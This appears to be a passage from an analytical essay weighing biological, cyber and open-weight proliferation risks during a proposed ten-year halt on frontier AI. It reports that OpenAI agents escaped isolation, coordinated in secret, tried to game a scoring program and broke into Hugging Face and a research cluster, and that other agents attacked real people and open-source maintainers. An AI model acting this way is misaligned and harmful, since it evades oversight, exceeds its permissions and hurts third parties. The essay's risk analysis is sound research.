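Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit organisation GovAI, estimates the danger from one kind of attack. One person, or a group of up to five, releases a contagious virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. In simplified form, the yearly hazard is

people able to make the virus × share of them who try each year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic

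Multiplying the hazard by the number of deaths in such an epidemic gives the expected deaths per year. The table shows his central estimates, first for the world without the AI abilities he is worried about and then with them. (They are medians from simulations, so they don't multiply exactly.)

| | Without these AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make the virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
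| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Deaths if one starts | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The second column assumes that AI enables another tenth of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers write a plan that experts would consider satisfactory. The number of people who can make such a virus rises elevenfold, but the hazard rises only about sevenfold because most of the added people have no specialist training. Righetti assumes that people without this training try far less often than trained biologists, even after he doubles the untrained group's present rate. AI of this kind doesn't change how well the virus spreads. Righetti estimates that expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year if AI also helped people discover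 more dangerous viruses.

The rate of attempts is the hardest number to check because so few people have ever tried. Righetti gives a range of 0.15% to 13% for his 1.0% estimate. He also asked six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to review the estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.1% a year without the AI abilities and 0.6% with them. If those rates stayed constant, they would come to 1.0% and 5.8% over a ten-year halt.

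These figures leave out governments, non-contagious weapons, and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Righetti therefore suggests reading them as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI with these abilities.

### What can rise while no model improves

A ten-year halt would stop the best general-purpose models from improving, but the number of people able to make a pathogen could still grow. During the halt, many more people would use the permitted models, and some would become much better at getting useful answers from them.

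Programmers can also build better tools around a fixed model, such as software that lets it search databases and run analyses. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, such tools can make a system more capable than the bare model and can bring out help that the model would otherwise have withheld.

Specialised models trained on biological data might keep improving too, because a treaty written to prevent superintelligence may not cover them. Laboratory equipment gets cheaper and more automated, so a novice needs less manual skill. Biology itself also advances, and Dickens's *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* identifies this as the main danger.

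These changes multiply one another, so the hazard can grow substantially even if each change is small. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.3% a year, and that more skilful users, better tools and cheaper laboratories each raise it by 5% a year. By the tenth year the hazard is 1.1%, nearly four times its starting level, and the total risk over the decade is about 6%, twice what it would be at a steady 0.3%. The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the real rates of increase.

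### The trial with novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters that normally screen requests turned off.

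The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus, though nobody made a dangerous one. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

The main test was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. They calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

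AI seemed to help somewhat. People who had it got further through the tasks, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. They did best at keeping human cells alive, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the others. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

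For the three central tasks, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. As a rough check, if every potential attacker were a novice like these and AI changed only their chance of success, a hazard of 0.3% a year would become about 0.4%, or 0.7% at the top of the range. Over ten years, the total risk would be 3.9%, or 6.8% at the top of the range, compared with 3.0% without AI. On this evidence, mid-2025 models could have doubled the danger from novices but probably did not multiply it by five or ten.

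In some ways the trial made the work easier than an attack would be. The researchers supplied the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project, and participants did not have to hide what they were doing. Righetti, also one of the trial's senior authors, based his worrying scenario on ten more graduates in every hundred succeeding at a harder task, while the trial found that about one fewer in every hundred succeeded.

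In other ways the study may understate what AI can do for a determined person. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed analysis. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised systems make fewer such errors, and warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

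People who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at the cell task, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. This is weak evidence against the idea that practice alone would make a fixed model much more dangerous. But eight weeks is a short time to learn compared with the 500 weeks a halt would last.

A halt signed in January 2027 would freeze AI about a year and a half beyond the models that the novices used in the trial. The most relevant experiment would therefore be a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, but nobody appears to have published one.

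### Why test scores are a poor guide

Before the trial, most of the worry about biological misuse came from written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the trial, novices who could consult o3 whenever they liked completed the central tasks no more often than people without it.

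AI helps novices much more when the work is done at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study in which novices with language models answered biological questions 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet. But the novices with models did worse than the models did alone, so the novices still limited what AI could contribute.

The 2024 review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that research on the subject was young, often speculative and sometimes weak in its methods. Sceptics can now cite a proper experiment that found little effect, but it does not settle the question because it tested one kind of user, and perhaps not the most dangerous one.

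*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than a complete novice, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Experts need less help, so AI mostly saves them time, but they start much closer to success. There seems to be no published trial of how much AI helps people with basic training or experts in a real laboratory.

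### What the developers have found

The developers test more experienced people, though only in written exercises. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model, describes a test of 33 biologists with doctoral-level training. Those with the model planned a dangerous project more successfully than those with only the internet, averaging 0.64 against 0.37, but no plan was fully workable. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on a test of correcting laboratory procedures, below the experts' 54%.

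Both companies set thresholds in advance that are supposed to trigger stronger protection. Broadly, a model reaches the lower one if it could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could help experts develop new kinds. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company nevertheless judged that the model had not reached its higher threshold, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons.

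That is more worrying than the novice trial, because well-resourced groups already have much of the skill and equipment that beginners lack. But there are far fewer of them, and their interest in causing a pandemic may be low, since it would be hard to keep a contagious disease away from their own supporters. A threshold is only a judgement about what a model can do, made by the company that sells it. Turning that judgement into a yearly probability also requires estimating how many such groups exist and how often they would try.

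According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, government AI institutes such as the UK's, as well as AI companies, treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible possibility. "Credible" could mean a yearly chance of 0.1% or of 5%. Over a ten-year halt, the chance of at least one attack would be about 1% in the first case and 40% in the second.

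### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The main attempt to quantify the danger is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and then how their answers would change if AI had particular abilities.

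The median expert's baseline forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The influenza forecast fell back to 0.4% if developers kept the most capable models private and protected them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse), and governments required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

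The last column shows what each yearly figure would come to over a ten-year halt if it stayed the same throughout.

| The median expert's forecast | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic forecast | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

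The basic forecast already includes whatever AI the experts expected to exist in 2028, so it doesn't describe a world without AI. Even so, they thought dangerous AI abilities could multiply the risk about fivefold, and that ordinary safeguards could undo roughly nine-tenths of the increase.

AI has already met the condition for the 1.5% estimate, but that doesn't mean the yearly risk is now 1.5%. Most of those surveyed expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, whereas the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts probably took a high test score as a sign that AI would be useful in a laboratory, and the novice trial gives good reason to doubt that link.

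In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts to predict the results of the trial. The median respondent expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the central tasks, about five times the actual share. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, lower than the previous figure, although o3 had matched the virologists months earlier.

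When 65 of them answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The new median was 0.2% a year. Parry and colleagues then asked what a future trial would have to find to change their minds. If a quarter of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, their median estimate would be 0.7% a year. If half of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. If the annual risk stayed constant for ten years, the total risk would be 2.0% at 0.2% a year, 6.8% at 0.7% and 12.3% at 1.3%.

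Most respondents did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Across the two surveys, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would improve and overestimated how soon it would provide practical help. The fast progress on tests is therefore weak evidence that practical help is about to increase sharply, though it shows how easily these forecasts could be wrong.

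The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, or 0.05% to 9.6% over ten years. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the results and one another's forecasts, which may reflect both learning and conformity to the group.

Parry and colleagues count accidents as well as attacks, and include outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage even if fewer than 100,000 people die. Part of their 0.2% figure is the ordinary risk of a laboratory leak. Withdrawing today's AI models would not remove that risk, but a safe superintelligence might.

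For the models that a halt in January 2027 would freeze, 0.2% to 0.7% a year looks like a reasonable guess for the chance of an epidemic of this size. That would mean a 2% to 7% chance over the ten years. The lower annual figure fits the trial, and the higher one allows for newer models being several times as helpful. A good trial with 2026 models could raise or lower the estimate.

### Why the figure will not stay constant

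Accumulating one yearly figure over ten years assumes that the capabilities of attackers and defenders don't change. The total depends heavily on when safeguards are introduced. By the institute's estimates, if AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the hazard is 1.25% a year without safeguards and 0.4% with them.

| Safeguards during a ten-year halt | Total risk |
|---|---|
| In force throughout | 3.9% |
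| In force from the fourth year | 6.4% |
| In force for three years, then lost | 9.5% |
| Never in force | 11.8% |

Developers' safeguards would stop working if someone stole a model or published one of equal ability that anyone could alter, though checks on DNA orders would still help. Attackers may also learn from failed attempts, their own or other people's, and a risk figure measured in 2027 would then be too low for later years.

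The same figure could be too high if defences improve. Screening and layered protection against outbreaks can get better while the models stay the same, and police may also get better at recognising people who use AI to prepare an attack.

A first attack would change the risk of later ones. A strong response to the first epidemic can make a second less likely, so multiplying the yearly figure by the number of years may overstate how many attacks to expect. But a successful attack might also encourage imitators by showing that it can be done, and the weak investment in defences after COVID-19 is a reason not to count on a strong response. Neither effect changes the ten-year totals, which measure the chance of a first epidemic.

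### Mass casualties and extinction

The evidence supports taking the risk of a mass-casualty attack seriously. Righetti's estimates imply that AI reaching his thresholds would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or 120,000 over a ten-year halt. The most likely outcome over those ten years is that nobody would die in such an attack, but there is a small chance that millions would.

Extinction is a much smaller risk, and the evidence about it is far weaker. The novice trial tested skills needed to make known kinds of virus, and both Forecasting Research Institute surveys used thresholds far below extinction.

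*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives two sets of estimates for the risk of extinction from genetically engineered pandemics, and both put the present risk at about zero. In the more optimistic set, the risk rises to 0.0002% a year from around 2038, when science may have made such pathogens possible. In the other, which broadly matches specialists' views, it rises to 0.0228% a year from around 2037. Over ten years at those rates, the risk would be 0.002% in the first set and 0.23% in the second.

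On that timetable, the danger of extinction would begin at about the time a ten-year halt signed in January 2027 was due to end, unless AI sped up biology and brought the date forward. This gives some support to the idea that, during most of the halt, engineered pandemics could kill millions but not everyone.

The hundredfold gap between the two estimates fits a pattern from an earlier forecasting tournament. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters there generally gave lower figures than specialists for both catastrophe and extinction from biological causes. Superforecasters predicted the result of the novice trial more accurately, and virologists did worst. This is only a modest reason to lean towards the lower figures, because predicting how students will do in a laboratory is very different from predicting whether someone will invent a pathogen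 that kills everyone.

Even the higher figure, the specialists' 0.0228% a year, is small compared with the hazards that would justify ending a halt. Under Binder's rule, with the 20% starting risk from superintelligence used earlier, a ten-year halt is worth completing unless the existential hazard exceeds about 0.8% a year, which is about 35 times the specialists' figure. The estimates leave out a collapse from which survivors never recover. If such a collapse were three times as likely as extinction, the combined hazard would be about 0.09% a year. That is nearly all of the 0.1% that Carlsmith allows for all background dangers together, but still too low to end the halt in this example.

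For someone mainly concerned with mass death, the comparison is closer, because a 2% to 7% chance of a large epidemic is a serious drawback of waiting. Ending the halt is still a poor way to reduce that risk, because keeping models private and checking DNA orders could remove much of the added danger without anyone building a more powerful system.

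## Cyberattacks and uncontrolled agents over years of available AI

Cyber danger is more likely than biological danger to fall during a ten-year halt, because programmers can repair software. People's bodies will be about as vulnerable to a new virus in 2037 as in 2027.

A model that has stopped improving can find only some of the flaws in a program. Once programmers have fixed those, an attacker gains little by running the same model on that program again. If an AI developer gives a new model first to the companies that maintain important software, those companies can fix many of the flaws before attackers find them. But programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, some older equipment never gets repaired, and more attackers gain access to the model over time. The danger from cyberattacks should therefore jump when a new ability spreads, then fall at a rate that depends on how quickly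 people make repairs.

### How fast repairs reduce the danger

Suppose the permitted models can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software in use when the halt begins, and new code adds 100 more each year. The table shows how many remain if defenders fix the same share of them every year.

| Share fixed each year | At the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
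| 50% | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 225 | 200 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 850 | 650 | 540 | 430 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The number of flaws eventually settles at the number added each year divided by the share fixed each year. A halt can reduce the number added, because programmers can check new code with the same models that attackers will use. It also prevents better models from exposing flaws everyone had missed. If a new model exposed another 1,000 each year, defenders who fixed half of all flaws annually would still face about 2,200 in the long run.

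An attacker may need only one flaw, so halving the number of flaws may not halve the danger. If a company's network has twenty flaws that would each let an attacker in, and the company has a 90% chance of fixing each one, there is still an 88% chance that at least one remains. Attacks on well-protected networks usually need several flaws in a row, and fixing any one of them blocks the attack. If each attack needs three flaws and defenders fix half of all flaws, seven in eight attacks no longer work. Repairs therefore help most in organisations that already have several layers of protection.

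Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so the speed at which they can exploit it matters too. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines each week. If attackers need two weeks to build a working attack from the published patch, a quarter of the machines are still exposed when they start, compared with 91% if an AI model lets them build it in a day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also tells them to disconnect old systems that they cannot patch or monitor.

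Many weaknesses are already familiar. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports the NCSC's finding that energy and other critical sectors still rely on equipment never meant for the internet. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through public-facing software, phishing, misuse of real accounts or remote access. A security executive told ITPro he was frustrated to still be discussing default passwords. A halt would give owners years to replace vulnerable equipment before they faced a better model, but some of these problems are decades old, so extra time alone may not be enough.

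### What the models can break into

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how quickly the models' cyber abilities are growing. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

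In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The length nearly triples in a year at the older rate and grows nearly sixfold at the newer one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the task set is now too easy to measure the best models.

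AISI also builds simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, and an earlier result from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

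| Model | Simulated network | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

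Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection was not running. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would still have to get in and then avoid the defenders or act faster than them. But AISI calls the results a lower bound on what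 the models can do, and the NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the newest models can probably break into some British organisations unaided. He expects defenders to be able to detect such attacks, which helps only if they react in time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a halt signed in January 2027 would freeze AI at roughly this level. A halt signed in July 2026 might have frozen it at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at the UK cyberattack test that Astra passed.

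Even a frozen model can become more effective. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in its earlier simulated networks and thought a larger budget would probably have improved the results. If the price of running GPT-6.2 Astra halved every two years, a $168 attack would cost about $5 by the end of the halt. Attacking 100,000 networks would then cost about $500,000 instead of $17 million. Defenders would also benefit, since a company could test its own network more often, but it would still have to pay someone to fix what the model found.

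### The Critical designation

OpenAI classifies its models by how much harm they could do. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at this level. In September, OODA Loop reports, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed there.

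OpenAI made this judgement about its own product, but an outside company, Irregular, also found a large improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

The public version of Astra has safeguards. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of at least one success. In practice, OpenAI watches suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to them. Those controls would not apply to a stolen copy, or to an open-weight model of similar ability, which Haigh expects to exist during 2027.

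Attackers are already using AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The NCSC received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The increase could be the start of the expected jump, but alarming news that month may also have made victims more likely to report attacks and blame AI for them.

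### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction, can also do damage that nobody asked for. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI gives its account in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it independently in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

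In May, while OpenAI was training new models, it had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from one another, but some had tasks that required files they could not reach. The agents shared an internal server that supplied software, and one left a note there asking others for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and by late May some had used what they learned there to reach the internet.

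An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time. In late June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing the server, but OpenAI reports that the staff on call did not think they needed to stop it. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Its security leaders still did not understand that the agents had been communicating.

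The tests used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July they created a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and one agent gave assignments to hundreds of others.

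Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden data without completing the tasks. But they had read about ExploitGym online, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the data. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part, using login details exposed online and previously unknown flaws. They ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how the data was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

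Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board as the attack grew, and over 90% of them quickly joined it, even though agents recognised that it was outside their tasks. One agent stopped because it had no authorisation, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to join and called the attack unethical.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

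The exact numbers are less certain than the main events. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, read most of the transcripts. About 7% of those transcripts contained small falsifications that the agents under investigation had made to test ways of fooling the scoring program. OpenAI could also remove confidential information before publication, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

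### Uncontrolled agents during a halt

The model mainly responsible was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A halt in January 2027 would leave more capable models in use, so it would not remove the danger of uncontrolled agents.

Holding AI below superintelligence would remove some of the conditions that led to the attack, though. The agents' cheating and unauthorised communication became more common as OpenAI trained a new model, and the attack happened in a test with many safeguards turned off. Companies that were not building more capable models would have fewer reasons to run such tests. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym.

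OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and the next one may look different. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone can prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

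During a halt, the agents would not become more capable in that way, but people would probably use many more of them. Suppose one agent in a million causes a serious break-in, and the number of agents started each year grows from 10 million to 100 million. The expected number of break-ins then rises from 10 to 100 a year, and safeguards would have to prevent nine in ten of them to keep the number at 10. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It could continue this work during a halt and test it on models that stayed much the same from year to year.

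Like OpenAI, AISI lost control of agents in 2026. It disclosed in August that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken "sustained action against real people". AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began watching tests as they ran. GPT-6 Astra's better cyber skills had evidently not made it reliably obedient. In independent tests, it went beyond its instructions and attempted attacks on people who maintain open-source software, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

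Christiano argues that the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course that an attempted AI takeover would. The differences are large, though. The agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take control permanently. They were only trying to get a passing score, and they stopped when their runs ended. Christiano's near-term fear concerns systems much more capable than today's, which is a reason to halt before building them. A halt would come too late if the models it permitted could already carry out a takeover.

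### Whether cyber harm could become a catastrophe

Hugging Face recovered by closing the routes that had let the agents run code, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing its login details, and it found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or data, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Its staff had trouble getting help from commercial AI models because the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. They used an open-weight Chinese model on their own computers instead. A government that restricted powerful models during a halt would need a quick way to give defenders access.

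Most victims of cyberattacks can recover by disconnecting machines, restoring data from backups and fixing the flaw the attackers used. An attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took some online services down for days, which is serious for people who depend on benefits but much less harmful than a pandemic.

The harm could be much greater if many essential services failed together. Hospitals, water companies and power grids often use the same software, so one flaw could expose thousands of them. A long power cut could kill people by stopping hospital equipment and water pumps, and replacing damaged machinery can take much longer than restoring data. There may also be too few experts to help everyone. The NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, and at that rate 5,000 simultaneous incidents would take it about fifteen years. Recovery would be far quicker than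 that because private firms would do much of the work and hospitals would come first, but many organisations would still have to wait.

Uncontrolled agents could make recovery harder by breaking back into computers after defenders clean them. OpenAI cleared the first message board in early July, and the agents built another within days. Defenders could remove the lasting network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears only by cleaning machines faster than the agents could take them over again.

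According to Rai in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks today's systems cannot yet cause as much damage as may be possible in the next few years. He warns that major incidents could begin as early as 2027. If he is right, an early halt would prevent some of the worst cyberattacks, but attackers would still have years to learn how to use the permitted models.

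The MIT FutureTech survey's figure of about 3% a year covers both cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons and includes purely financial catastrophes, so it is weak evidence about existential risk. More than a quarter of these catastrophes would have to end in extinction or permanent collapse for the existential part to reach 0.8% a year, the level at which a ten-year halt stops being worth completing in the earlier example. That share seems far too high for cyberattacks, because people can repair much of the damage. A cyberattack could add to existential risk indirectly, by starting a war or by letting someone steal a powerful model, and restoring a backup would not undo the theft.

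## How capable models spread during a partial pause

Theft is only one way that others might acquire an ability a careful developer wanted to keep private. Rival companies can build the same ability themselves, or copy it by training a model on a better model's answers. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download the model. Training also gets cheaper every year, so people who could not afford a given ability at first eventually can.

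If the January 2027 halt binds only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it could not remove capabilities that already exist. It could only affect how soon others reach the three companies' level and how soon anyone exceeds it.

### How far behind the others are

Among models that trail the frontier, open-weight models are the easiest to measure because anyone can test them. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model and finding the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

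The lag also depends on the ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI warns that these results can't be used to infer other abilities, so they don't show how soon an open-weight model will match the best closed ones in biology. They also don't show whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

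Later estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, bases that estimate on Epoch AI's cyber index and finds that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures general ability. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a single measurement can mislead.

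The true gap is probably wider than these figures suggest. Closed developers do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their makers cannot prepare them for. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that some companies hosting open-weight models for testers may run them badly, which would lower their scores. A model can also be close behind in general ability but much further behind in a dangerous skill. Raschka puts the earlier Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at release, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind on cyberattacks.

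In most of this evidence, open-weight models lag the leading models by three months to a year. The evidence covers only open-weight models, and a rival that keeps its best models private could be closer.

### What happens to the lead

If other developers are six months behind the three companies when the pause begins in January 2027, and they keep up their pace, they match the companies' frozen models in July 2027. By January 2028 they are six months ahead, and the world's best models come from developers who did not join the pause.

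They may not keep up that pace, since some of their progress comes from knowing which abilities are possible and copying some of the leader's work. If their speed halved once they had nobody to follow, they would catch up with the leader in January 2028. If it fell to a quarter, they would catch up in January 2029, with eight years of the halt left.

A pause by the leaders can also deprive defenders of warning. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, so defenders have some months to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it (Toner's adaptation buffer). If the leaders stop, the next new ability may appear first in an open-weight model. The table shows what happens to an ability that is six months of normal progress beyond the frozen models, assuming the followers publish their weights at once.

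| | Someone first has the ability | Anyone can download it | Warning for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | July 2027 | January 2028 | 6 months |
| Leaders pause, others keep their pace | January 2028 | January 2028 | None |
| Leaders pause, others slow to half speed | January 2029 | January 2029 | None |
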